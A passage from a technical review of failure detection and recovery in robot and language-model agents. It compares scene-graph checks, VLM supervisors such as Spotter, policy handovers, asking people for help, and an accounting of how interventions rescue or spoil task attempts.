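2. It retrieves the stored graphs for the same step, including those from other tasks. Picking up a pot to water a plant can serve as a reference for boiling water.
3. If at least one stored graph is similar enough, the robot carries out the step.
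4. Otherwise, GPT-4o compares the descriptions and decides whether the scene is suitable. If it is, the system stores the graph and the robot continues. If not, the model explains the problem and the system writes a corrected plan.

The similarity score is the mean of three parts:

*S* = (*S*_node + *S*_edge + *S*_struc) / 3

The node score is the sum of the similarities of matched objects, divided by the number of distinct objects in the two graphs. The edge score is the share of distinct relations that match. The structure score starts at 1 and falls as matched objects differ more in their number of relations.

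Suppose the stored graph contains a pot on a counter, and the current graph also has an apple on the pot. Two of the three objects match perfectly, so the node score is 0.67. One of the two relations matches, for a score of 0.5. The pot has two relations in the current graph and one in the stored graph. If the formula divides this difference by 2, the structure score is 0.75. The mean of the three scores is 0.64, well below the threshold, which is 0.9 in the paper's description of its method and 0.85 in its main experiments.

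The score measures how large a difference is but not whether it is dangerous. A loaf of bread on the counter beside the pot would give the same 0.64 as the apple because it also adds one object and one relation, even though it blocks nothing. GPT-4o has to tell the two cases apart. In a graph with 20 other objects, each adding about one relation, the apple would lower the score only to about 0.95, and the robot would continue without asking GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues limit the graph to objects relevant to the step, which reduces this risk if the system recognises the apple as relevant.

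The stored scenes can also be wrong. The store starts empty in the experiments, and the published algorithm adds a scene when GPT-4o approves it, before the robot has completed the step. If GPT-4o approves the apple by mistake, the same scene will later pass without another check.

#### Results on failure scenarios

The main tests used simulated kitchens and the 100 scenarios of RoboFail. In 68 of those scenarios, a robot could detect the failure before acting. The team also built 150 new scenarios for early detection. The table gives task success in percent. REFLECT is an earlier system that summarises the robot's actions and replans after a failure.

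| Method | Time of check | RoboFail, detectable before acting | RoboFail, detectable only afterwards | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | After the task | 66.2 | 56.3 | 58.7 |
| REFLECT-online | After each step | 69.1 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o with images | Before each step | 48.5 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| Scene graphs | Before each step | 73.5 | 71.9 | 78.7 |

The scene-graph method did best on all three sets. It beat REFLECT-online by 4 to 7 points on RoboFail and by 12 points on the scenarios that the team designed. The robot also finished those scenarios sooner, in 143 seconds on average, compared with 169 for REFLECT-online. Checking early explains only part of the method's advantage, because GPT-4o with images also checked before each step and did worse than both versions of REFLECT.

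In an ablation, the full method detected 94.0% of failures. Detection fell to 70.3% without the edge score, 74.7% without the node score, 82.7% without the structure score, and 84.3% when the system ignored which step the robot was about to perform. Task success fell from 75.7% to 37.7% when the system replanned without an explanation.

Every scenario contains a failure, so the evaluation gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. If the similarity score raises a false alarm and GPT-4o then approves the scene, the only consequence is one extra model call. The paper does not report how often GPT-4o wrongly rejects a suitable scene.

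A test on 30 real failures suggests that a simple list of objects provides much of the benefit of a scene graph. GPT-4o detected 57% of the failures from images and 77% from scene graphs. Adding a list of the objects raised these rates to 80% and 83%, a difference of one case. In one of the real scenes, the robot was about to pick up a pot to boil water. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved the step with the image, but with the scene graph it detected that a kettle occupied the burner the robot would need later.

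### Repairing the plan after a failed step

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, run no check before a step. When the simulator reports that a step has failed, a language model answers up to three questions:

1. Does the task need this step? If a robot fails to clean a mug that is already clean, it can move on.
2. Is a precondition missing? A robot holding a knife has to put it down before it can pick up the pot. It performs the missing steps and tries again.
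3. Is there another way to achieve the same result, such as using a different pot?

A fourth stage runs after the whole plan if the task has still not succeeded. The model compares the scene with the task and adds any missing steps. This can repair a plan whose steps all worked but which left out something important, such as washing a dirty cup.

The team tested the method on TEACh, a set of simulated household tasks that the robot has to work out from a conversation between two people. With GPT-4o, recovery raised success from 24.9% to 36.5% on the "seen" set and from 22.1% to 31.2% on the "unseen" set. When GPT-4o reasoned about the same information without separate stages, success reached 30.9% and 27.5%. Slightly over half of the gain came from adding recovery in any form, and the rest came from dividing it into stages.

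On the "seen" set, removing either the precondition stage or the final stage lowered success to 32.0%, and removing both lowered it to 26.0%, close to the result without recovery. Removing the workaround stage lowered it by only about one percentage point. That stage's suggestions included making a salad with apples instead of lettuce, a substitution the benchmark does not accept.

Most failures had causes that a better plan could not easily fix. The robot could not find an object in 41.1% of failed steps and stood in the wrong position in 32.2%. The three most common missing preconditions, such as trying to slice something without a knife, accounted for only 10.2%. Yet GPT-4o labeled 93% of the cases that reached it as missing a precondition, and only 14% of the steps handled at that stage then succeeded. GPT-4o also classified 66% of failed steps as important, while the smaller Qwen2.5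 7B classified only 25% that way.

These results depend on perfect perception. The simulator supplies the objects and their states. The final stage starts only if the task has failed, and a real robot would have to determine for itself whether it had.

#### Learning to correct a plan from physical feedback

*Recover, Don't Just Continue* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Embodied-Corrector, which learns to diagnose failed steps from images and a record of the robot's actions. It outputs whether the step succeeded, what went wrong, which step comes next and how to perform it.

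For the training data, a program copies the simulator's state just before a step in a successful run. It then changes one factor, such as the grasp pose, the timing of the gripper or the choice of object, and replays the step. The team keeps the example only if the failure is visible and the robot can still recover. The change is the known cause of the failure, and a replayed correction provides the recovery plan. With additional successful examples, the dataset contains 148,415 runs.

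The model first learns to judge and explain the outcome, then to plan from a correct explanation. In use, however, it has to plan from its own explanation, which may be wrong. The last training stage compares the probability of each word in the plan under both explanations:

*s* = *q* − *p*

Here *q* is the word's probability after the correct explanation, and *p* is its probability after the model's own explanation. Suppose the robot never grasped a carton, but the model attributes the failure to the placement. If "grasp" has a probability of 0.7 after the correct explanation and 0.2 after the wrong one, the difference of 0.5 reinforces "grasp". The method weakens negative signals where the model is uncertain, because those signals tend to be noisy.

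On held-out failures, Embodied-Corrector judged the outcome correctly in about 80% of cases, compared with 53% for navigation and 58% for manipulation for GPT-5.5. It named the cause in 58% of navigation cases and 55% of manipulation cases, compared with 40% and 43% for GPT-5.5. The test failures came from the same procedure as Embodied-Corrector's training data, which favours it. GPT-5.5 chose the next step equally well without this training.

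A more useful test gave the diagnosis to GPT-5.5, which wrote the robot's program. Averages over the ten test conditions show how much the diagnosis helped:

| Source of the correction | Mean success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 itself | 65.2% |
| Untrained version of the corrector | 55.0% |
| Embodied-Corrector | 68.9% |

The 13.9-point gain reported in the abstract is relative to the untrained version. The gain over GPT-5.5 correcting itself is 3.7 points. Advice from the untrained version lowered success by 10 points.

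Embodied-Corrector raised the success rate of the VLA π0.5 on familiar multi-step tasks from 7.1% to 12.5%, and on new ones from 1.2% to 7.3%. Success on short tasks fell, apparently because the rewritten instructions were less familiar to the VLA than the originals.

On a real Piper arm, with 100 episodes per setting, the success rate rose from 45% to 62% for π0.5 and from 51% to 70% for another VLA, LingBot-VLA. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the robot could make up to ten correction attempts per episode, and the corrector also divided the task into shorter instructions. There was no control that retried or used short instructions without a diagnosis, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributed.

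### Sound plans stopped, slips overlooked

A wrong description of the scene can stop a plan that was working. In FRAMES, the monitor reported a collision in three safe approaches because the robot's hands looked close to the box, even though the monitor's input included changes in contact. It also rejected one correct placement because the robot still appeared to be holding the box.

DoReMi's results depended heavily on this accuracy. In a food-collecting task with many objects, the original VLM gave the wrong answer in 35 of 138 checks. If "positive" in the paper's error table means that the constraint held, 27 of these errors were false alarms. Fine-tuning on only 128 labelled images reduced the errors to 7 and raised simulated success from 37% to 91% at the highest drop rate. On a real humanoid, it raised success in a similar task from 20% to 90%. Before fine-tuning, DoReMi's frequent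 checks did no better on the humanoid than Inner Monologue's checks after each step, which also reached 20%.

Some systems require evidence from several images before they accept a condition. *Cybo-Waiter* (Ren, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures object positions with a depth camera and counts a condition as met only if it holds for a set number of consecutive frames. On a real humanoid, its supervisor raised total successes across three long tasks from 18 to 24 out of 30 attempts. This gain is promising but statistically uncertain.

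Checking a condition over more frames does not help if the condition is wrong. In a sample desk-tidying plan from Ren and colleagues, the robot has to put a cup in a container, but the success condition is that the table supports the cup for ten frames. A cup that never left the table would meet that condition. A language model that writes both the step and its test can make a mistake that the test cannot reveal.

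Checks between steps also can't catch a failure while the step is still running. If the pot slips on the way to the sink, Yu and colleagues' method can detect it only when the next step is about to start. This can still be early enough. On a real arm, their system detected before a placing step that a doll was still in its original basket. It could catch the missed lime too if the plan had separate steps for picking up and placing. If the plan treats the transfer as one step, the next check comes after the arm has reached the plate.

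Shorter steps or checks during a step reduce the delay, but some slips are still too fast to catch in time. A cup dropped from one metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, so a monitor that checks once a second will often detect the fall only after the cup has landed. The robot can then replan and pick up the cup, unless it has broken. More frequent checks also create more chances to interrupt a sound plan, a drawback that the ALFWorld results help to measure (see "When do alarms raise task completion, and when do they lower it?").

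## What should the robot do after an alarm?

Nudging the gripper, rewriting the rest of a chunk and replanning all return control to the base policy within moments, so they work only if the policy can finish the task from wherever the failure has left the arm. The simplest intervention is to stop the robot, tell the policy what went wrong and let it try again, which depends entirely on the policy's ability to recover from that position.

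### Can the policy repair its own error?

Li and colleagues tested this before building Spotter, using the VLA π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, a world action model, on RoboCasa's pick-and-place tasks. An oracle, a program with access to the simulator's true state, detected each failed grasp as soon as it happened. The policy then had three more attempts, and the team counted the error as repaired if any of them lifted the object. Each setting covered 320 failed grasps. The team tried three kinds of help:

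- **Resampling.** The program restored the simulator to the start of the failed chunk and ran the policy with three different random seeds.
- **Verbal feedback.** The scene stayed as it was. A VLM received the camera images and the information that the grasp had failed, and wrote a short instruction for the next attempt. Only π0.5 took part, because Cosmos Policy accepts no instructions except those it was trained on.
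- **Recovery training.** The team fine-tuned each policy on recoveries from its own episodes, then repeated the resampling test.

These attempts repaired only 7.5% to 9.7% of failures, and after recovery training the rates were 8.1% for Cosmos Policy and 8.4% for π0.5. Even perfect detection therefore helps little if the robot simply retries. Across all 24 RoboCasa tasks, making the arm retreat and the policy try again after the oracle's alarm raised success rates only slightly compared with no alarm, from 66.7% to 67.1% for Cosmos Policy and from 62.5% to 63.1% for π0.5.

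The result for recovery training is less general, because only about 3% of ordinary episodes contained a usable recovery. Better training data may help a great deal. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a small add-on network trained to adjust a frozen policy using the history of the episode. The team tested it on a real robot making pour-over coffee, at two steps that involve handling the filter. After a failure, plain retries completed these steps in 14 and 8 of 100 trials, compared with 94 and 82 with the add-on. Plain retries were about as ineffective as in Li and colleagues' test, but a policy can evidently learn to recover, at least at particular steps of one task.

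### Can anything pick the right correction?

A robot could also generate several corrections and execute the most promising one. For their second test, Li and colleagues saved the simulator's state just after a failed grasp, sampled eight continuations from Cosmos Policy and ran each for 32 steps. They paired every successful continuation with every failed one from the same state and measured how often a scorer ranked the successful one higher. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time. For comparison, they repeated the test from states just before a successful grasp.

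Two scorers were clearly better than chance before a successful grasp. One was the policy's own estimate of success, and the other measured how well a candidate's predicted future agreed with the average prediction. Both lost most of this advantage after a failure. Two other scorers were close to chance in both situations.

VLMs, given only images from around the saved state and each candidate's predicted future, did little better. After a failure, GPT-6 Astra ordered 53% of the pairs correctly and Qwen 51%. Before a successful grasp, they ordered 57% and 53% correctly, so the failure explains only part of their low accuracy. The candidates also differ very little, since they all come from the same policy in the same state.

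Li and colleagues argue that a judge needs the history of the episode, including the failed attempt, to tell a recovery from a repeated mistake. They did not repeat the ranking test with that history added, so their evidence for this is Spotter's overall performance.

### Spotter's screener and judge

Spotter uses a VLM to correct errors but leaves the base policy in charge the rest of the time. A fast screener and a stronger judge share the supervision:

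1. The policy finishes a chunk and goes straight on to the next. Meanwhile, the screener, a Qwen model running on local hardware, rates the finished chunk for signs of failure.
2. Two flagged checks in a row trigger a call to the judge, which is either the same Qwen model or GPT-6 Astra. A gripper that has closed almost completely, which suggests an empty grasp, normally triggers the call at once.
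3. The judge receives images, the robot's state and the history of the episode. It can let the policy continue, give up, or output a diagnosis and a plan of up to eight simple movements, such as lifting, shifting the gripper or retreating to an earlier pose. The arm stops following the policy only when the judge confirms an error.
4. The judge also outputs an expectation that the next images can test, for example that the gripper will stay at least partly open as the arm rises.
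5. The policy resumes control. At the next check, the judge may only observe. If the expectation was not met, its next repair has to be of a different kind, not the same movement with a new offset.

In the lime episode, the repair returns the arm to its pose before the miss and shifts the gripper to the right, because the gripper closed too far to the left on the first attempt.

#### How far the policy may run ahead

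The policy keeps moving while the supervisor works, so a verdict always concerns the past. Spotter limits this lag. If *j* is the latest chunk that the supervisor has checked, the policy may start chunk *i* only if

*i* − *j* ≤ *K*

With Cosmos Policy, *K* is 4 and a chunk lasts 16 steps. Once the supervisor has checked chunk 3, the policy may continue through chunk 7 but must wait before chunk 8, so the supervisor is never more than 64 steps behind. For π0.5, *K* is 2 and the limit is 50 steps.

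A larger *K* means less waiting, but lets the arm go further into a failure. This did no harm when the arm missed the lime, because only the arm's position had changed. If the arm has knocked an object over, the judge can locate it again and plan a new grasp, but if the object has fallen to the floor out of view, the attempt fails.

#### Success rates

The table gives success rates in percent. All the Spotter runs listed used one example episode from a separate set and a library of general lessons, such as gripping a long bottle in the middle. On RoboCasa, the policies had 1.8 times the usual step limit with and without Spotter.

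| Test | Policy alone | Spotter, Qwen judge | Spotter, GPT-6 Astra judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, Cosmos Policy | 67.9 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 64.3 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (Hard), π0.5 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 57.0 |
| Real Franka arm, π0.5 | 53 | – | 83 |

With GPT-6 Astra, Spotter raised Cosmos Policy's score on RoboCasa by 5.6 points and π0.5's by 7.5. The gains were larger on pick-and-place tasks (10.3 and 9.0 points) than on tasks such as opening doors and turning knobs (3.3 and 6.7). On the real arm, successes rose from 16 to 25 out of 30. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01), but 30 trials are too few to estimate its size precisely.

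Putting the VLM in charge of every step worked less well with the Qwen model. Harness VLA, a system of that kind, scored below the policies alone unless its VLM could also read from the simulator whether the task had succeeded. Without that information, it reached 65.2% with Cosmos Policy and 60.5% with π0.5.

#### Time and unnecessary interventions

With Qwen as the judge and no example episode, a successful episode took 13 seconds longer for Cosmos Policy and 16 seconds longer for π0.5. This version gained only about 4 points on RoboCasa. With an example episode, the extra time was 28 seconds for Cosmos Policy and 18 seconds for π0.5.

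Spotter adds far more time to failed episodes than to successful ones, because the judge keeps trying. Failed episodes took four to five times as long as they did without Spotter. The average time over all episodes rose from 63 to 181 seconds for Cosmos Policy and from 37 to 126 seconds for π0.5. Most of the added time therefore went into attempts that failed anyway.

Spotter seldom intervened unnecessarily. In about 85% of the episodes where Qwen intervened, the policy failed when it ran the same scene alone. In the other 15%, the policy would have succeeded without help. The share of unnecessary interventions was lower with GPT-6 Astra as the judge.

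Repair is the weaker part of Spotter. A single repair turned only 10 to 20% of the failures into successes. With one example episode, the rate was 13.5% for Qwen and 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates still compare well with the 7.5 to 9.7% that the policies managed on their own, because the policies had three attempts and only needed to lift the object, while Spotter had one attempt and had to complete the whole task.

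### Other ways to recover

Spotter needs a capable VLM. It also needs a depth camera to convert a point in an image into a position for the gripper.

| Intervention | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A VLM plans simple movements | A capable VLM and a depth camera | Most repairs fail, and each one takes time |
| The policy steers towards a familiar state | A policy that predicts images | A late alarm removes the benefit |
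| A stronger policy takes over | A second policy and enough time to finish | The switch can spoil a good attempt |
| A person decides or takes control | Someone who is available and attentive | Too many requests, or a human mistake |

#### Steering back to a familiar state

*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents B2FF, which works with VLAs that predict an image of the near future and then generate actions to reach it. B2FF steers the arm out of an unfamiliar situation by reusing images that the policy generated before anything went wrong.

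Before the robot moves, the VLA generates a chain of 12 images showing how the task should unfold. After an alarm, a small network called the selector scores up to five of them, from one place before the current stage to four places after it. The best-scoring image becomes the VLA's goal for the next five chunks, with no retraining of the VLA.

The team tested B2FF in 480 LIBERO episodes, disturbing each one by shifting the gripper, moving an object or tipping one over. The table shows averages over the four task groups when each method started its recovery right after the disturbance.

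| Response to the disturbance | Success |
|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 56.3% |
| Steer towards a random image from the chain | 57.1% |
| Generate a new goal image from the current scene | 59.6% |
| Steer towards a real image from earlier in the episode | 62.3% |
| Steer towards the selector's choice (B2FF) | 74.0% |
| Steer towards the best candidate, chosen with hindsight | 80.4% |

A familiar image helps only if it is the right one, since choosing at random gained almost nothing. The selector had an easier job than the one in Li and colleagues' second test, so the two results need not conflict. It learned from the outcomes of about 2,000 recovery attempts, and its candidate images show different stages of the task. It also receives recent history. In one task group, adding four earlier images raised success from 61.7% to 69.2%, or nine more successes in 120 episodes, which is modest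 evidence that history matters.

The timing of recovery matters just as much. When B2FF had to detect the disturbance itself, from the arm's movements and the state of the gripper, success fell from 74.0% to 64.4%. In another test, on the LIBERO group that varies the goal, success fell from 73.3% when recovery started immediately to 65.8% when it started 10 steps late and 58.3% when it started 40 steps late. The policy also reached 58.3% with no recovery, so the 40-step delay removed the whole benefit.

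Generating the images takes about 190 seconds before each episode, which would be impractical for many jobs. On a real UR5 arm, B2FF completed 55 of 90 disturbed trials. Shin and colleagues do not expect B2FF to fix a misunderstood instruction or a wrong choice of object. If the VLA has misunderstood the task, its familiar images are likely to contain the same mistake.

#### Handing over to a stronger policy

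To save compute, a robot could run a small policy most of the time and call a larger one when failure looks likely. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this with SmolVLA and π0.5, which is about nine times larger. A small network estimates the risk of failure from SmolVLA's internal features. When the risk crosses a threshold, π0.5 takes over for at least three action chunks. SmolVLA alone failed in 646 of the 700 starting conditions tested on LIBERO-Spatial.

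| Control | Failures rescued | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA alone | – | 7.7% |
| π0.5 takes over without regard to risk | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| π0.5 takes over at random moments | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| π0.5 takes over after an alarm (AEGIS) | 10.1% | 15.6% |
| SmolVLA retries from an earlier checkpoint | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| π0.5 throughout | 31.9% | 36.0% |

The alarm roughly doubled the number of rescues compared with handovers that didn't use it, although π0.5 was in control for a similar share of the time. But AEGIS also spoiled 10 of the 54 episodes (19%) in which SmolVLA would have succeeded, while it rescued only 10% of those in which SmolVLA would have failed. Overall success rose only because SmolVLA failed so often that rescues still outnumbered spoiled episodes.

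Retrying from a checkpoint, without a stronger policy, rescued more episodes than AEGIS did. But if the checkpoint restores the objects as well as the arm, a real robot could not retry this way.

The success rates in the main AEGIS experiment are also puzzlingly low. In a pilot on the same tasks, Chen measured about 33% for SmolVLA and 95% for π0.5. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) reports 67.3% and 94.0% for the same two models on LIBERO-Spatial. Something in the main experiment seems to have lowered both policies' success rates, so its results may not apply elsewhere.

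Nishio's system uses FIPER's alarm and keeps the larger model on a server. Before the handover, the robot opens its gripper, raises the arm and returns to its starting pose. The table gives success rates in percent.

| LIBERO group | Small VLA alone | Handover, no reset | Handover after reset | Large VLA throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 83.8 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 96.8 |
| Goal | 76.3 | 77.7 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
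| Spatial | 67.3 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 94.0 |
| Long | 35.0 | 48.4 | 63.6 | 93.2 |

Resetting the arm added 5.4 to 15.2 points, so even a strong policy benefits from starting in a familiar pose. Nishio did not test whether the small VLA could succeed by trying again after a reset, so it is unclear how much the larger model contributed. On the long tasks, the larger VLA completed only 49% of the episodes it took over.

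False alarms did little harm on the Object tasks. The system handed over 28 episodes that the small VLA would have completed alone, and all 28 still succeeded. But the handovers needed extra time, and these tests allowed 500 steps for an Object task instead of the usual 280. Under the usual limit, success was 82.4% with handovers and 82.0% without them. The section "When do alarms raise task completion, and when do they lower it?" covers how resets use up an episode's time.

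The main benefit of handovers is a lighter load on the server. Nishio estimates that on the Object tasks, one server could support about 12 robots with handovers, compared with two if the larger VLA controlled them all the time.

#### Asking a person

Sometimes the robot lacks information that only a person can give. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which handles this case for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model lists four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability. Conformal calibration on 400 labelled scenarios sets a cut-off for these probabilities. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

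Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. With an invented cut-off of 0.2, the robot asks which bowl to use when the plastic one has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. It goes ahead without asking when the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05.

This guarantee limits failures, unlike the one for alarm thresholds, which limits false alarms. With a target of 85%, at least 85% of tasks should succeed, provided new scenarios resemble the calibration set, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability given to the correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

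The last condition is hard to meet. In a kitchen test with a mobile robot and a target of 85%, the plans were correct 87% of the time, but only 76% of the tasks succeeded.

The person may also have to help often. In 50 trials with a real arm that sorted toy food according to someone's preferences, KnowNo had a target of 75% success and reached 74%, compared with 38% without help. The robot asked a question at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. The team made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clear instructions should ask less often. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, proposes reporting the share of time spent on interventions alongside the success rate.

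KnowNo would not have helped with the lime, because the instruction was clear and the plan was correct. After a physical failure, a person may have to take control of the arm. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, a 2026 study of remote help for robots, shows an operator picking up a bottle that a robot had dropped and placing it in a box. The operator then reported this to the language-model planner, which continued with the next object. In the same study, an operator's mistake while returning a robot to its starting pose made two robots collide.

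A robot can also learn when asking for help is worthwhile. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on records of how much earlier interventions had helped and how well the robot had managed alone. In tests, including a study with a physical robot, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse.

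### Delay is part of the choice

Delay can reduce success even if the arm waits for a correction and nothing else in the scene moves. In Nishio's tests, the simulator paused whenever the robot waited for the server. Success still fell by 1 to 5 points when the typical delay rose from a quarter of a second to half a second or more, probably because the robot was acting on older images.

If the arm keeps moving after an alarm, there may be very little time to start a recovery. The 40-step delay that cancelled B2FF's benefit lasts two seconds at 20 steps per second, the rate in Nishio's LIBERO tests. Some of the VLM checks described earlier take longer. B2FF produces a recovery chunk in 2.2 seconds if its goal images are ready in advance, or 7.6 seconds if the VLA has to generate a new one first.

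#### Turning a slow supervisor into a fast one

Another way to save time is to store the slow model's answers as simple rules. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) does this for a simulated mobile robot in a warehouse. The robot's controller can get stuck at obstacles missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor receives a report of about 40 facts, such as how long the robot has been standing still and what blocks its route. The supervisor can then make the robot replan, wait, turn, resume its route or call a person.

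At first, the language model GPT-6 Luna makes these decisions. Its answers become rules in a decision tree, which sorts situations through a series of simple tests. Once the model has confirmed a rule in two different episodes, the tree handles matching reports without the model. The tree takes about 6 microseconds, while the language model takes a median of 1.5 seconds.

After 200 training layouts, the team tested the tree without the language model on 20 new layouts where the controller alone always failed. A layout was handled correctly if the robot reached its goal, or called a person when no route existed. Averaged over three runs, the tree handled 18.3 layouts correctly, compared with 16.3 for the language model. The tree's decisions took effect 0.2 seconds (one control cycle) after the report, while the language model's took about 1.6 seconds (7.8 cycles). This speed may partly explain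 the tree's higher score, but its rules were also more consistent than answers the model generated anew each time. Hand-written rules did about as well as the tree, with 18 correct layouts.

To test whether each recovery was needed, Ceder and colleagues replayed training episodes with one recovery removed at a time. Only 41% of the recoveries had been needed, compared with 67% for the hand-written rules. Most of the others only delayed the robot. For example, the language model taught the tree to wait whenever a pedestrian was ahead. The rule seemed to work because pedestrians usually walked on, but the replays showed that the robot would have got through without waiting. The system retires a rule after ten such results if at most one replay has shown that the rule was needed. In some runs, however, the language model later taught the same rule again.

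These replays need a simulator that can repeat an episode almost exactly. A tree also needs simple inputs, such as the width of a gripper, so it could not work from camera images alone.

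## When do alarms raise task completion, and when do they lower it?

A supervisor raises task completion only if it rescues more attempts than it spoils, and accurate alarms do not guarantee that. An unneeded intervention may only delay the robot, but it can also spoil an attempt that was about to succeed, as some handovers in Chen's AEGIS did.

### Counting rescues and harms

Suppose the base policy fails in a share *p* of its episodes when it runs alone. With a supervisor, a share *r* of those failures become successes, and a share *d* of the successes become failures. The success rate then changes by

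*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is positive only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In AEGIS, the small policy failed in 92.3% of episodes on its own. Intervention rescued 10.1% of those episodes and caused failure in 18.5% of the episodes that would have succeeded. The resulting change in task completion is 0.923 × 0.101 − 0.077 × 0.185 = 0.079, which matches the measured rise from 7.7% to 15.6%. At these rescue and harm rates, intervention raises completion only when the policy's failure rate is above 0.185/0.286, or 65%. A policy that failed half the time would lose about 4 percentage points.

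Both rates combine detection with repair. If the supervisor catches a share *R* of failures and the intervention saves a share *a* of those, then *r* = *R* × *a*. If it raises false alarms in a share *F* of successes and the intervention spoils a share *b* of those, then *d* = *F* × *b*. Putting these into the condition, together with the earlier formula for precision, gives

precision > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

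If an intervention saves 20% of the episodes that would have failed and spoils 20% of those that would have succeeded, it raises task completion only when more than half of the alarms are correct. If it spoils only 2%, anything above one correct alarm in eleven is enough, so an intervention that rarely does harm can raise completion even with a poor detector.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

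Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this accounting on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing text commands. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from each step whether the agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks.

When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning to the agent's text. Each version ran with raw and with recalibrated probabilities, making four settings. The table gives success rates in percent for the agent alone and for the best of the four settings.

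| Agent | Questions (HotPotQA) | Assistant tasks (GAIA) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

On the question-answering and assistant tasks, even the best setting left success unchanged or lowered it by up to 30 points. The agents nearly always failed on ALFWorld, which the critic had never trained on. There, the best setting raised success by up to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.014) but close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

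#### The ALFWorld pilot

Before the full ALFWorld run, the team measured the three rates for Qwen-3-8B in a pilot with 50 tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, the rescue rate was 12%, and the harm rate was 56%. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so the equation predicts a small gain.

The pilot's published percentages are consistent with 150 runs, or 50 tasks with three random seeds each. Without the critic, the agent would have failed in 134 runs and succeeded in 16. The critic turned 16 of those failures into successes and 9 of the successes into failures, for a net gain of 7 runs, or 4.7 percentage points. One sentence in the paper also reports this gain for the full run of 202 tasks, but the results table for that run shows a gain of at most 2.1 points from undoing actions and 2.8 from warnings.

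The harm rate is very uncertain because it is based on 16 successes. Its 95% range runs from about a third to three quarters, which puts the break-even failure rate between about 73% and 87%. Some outcomes may also have changed by chance, because an agent with random sampling can succeed on one run and fail on the next without any critic. These chance changes inflate both rates but largely cancel in the net result.

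The equation must give the right answer for the runs that supplied its rates, because it only counts outcomes. Applying those rates to new tasks makes it a forecast. Vasudev and colleagues successfully forecast the full ALFWorld run using rates from the ALFWorld pilot, but they advise against carrying rates from one kind of task to another. Their pooled counts for the other two benchmarks are hard to reconcile with the table above. They list 58 rescues and 13 harms for GLM-4.7, although its success rate did not rise on either benchmark.

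#### Why good predictions did not help

On HotPotQA, all the harm came from alarms in the agent's first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, the agent immediately identified the actress from *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. An alarm made it search instead, the search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

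The timing of the alarms made surprisingly little difference with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. Task completion was 57% for the agent alone, 51% when the critic intervened at the standard threshold, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%, still below the agent alone. The same kind of rule brought no gain on ALFWorld.

The team also estimated that a perfect critic that intervened only in failing attempts would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points. A robot can rarely do this, because its first attempt changes the scene.

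### The same risk can call for different actions

The critic estimated how likely the agent was to fail, but whether to intervene depends on how much intervening would improve the outcome. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on ALFWorld in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They replayed an agent's attempt up to a chosen step and then tried each available action: continuing, handing over to an expert or giving up.

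Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% and giving up in 48%. Both groups spanned the same range of risk scores, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help because it keeps them in the same order.

The team then trained a controller on the results of the actions tried. The controller used the same kind of information as the failure predictor, such as the step number and the agent's stated confidence. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, took over when called.

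| Rule | Handovers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |
| Decide by predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Decide by predicted value of each action | 35% | 45% |

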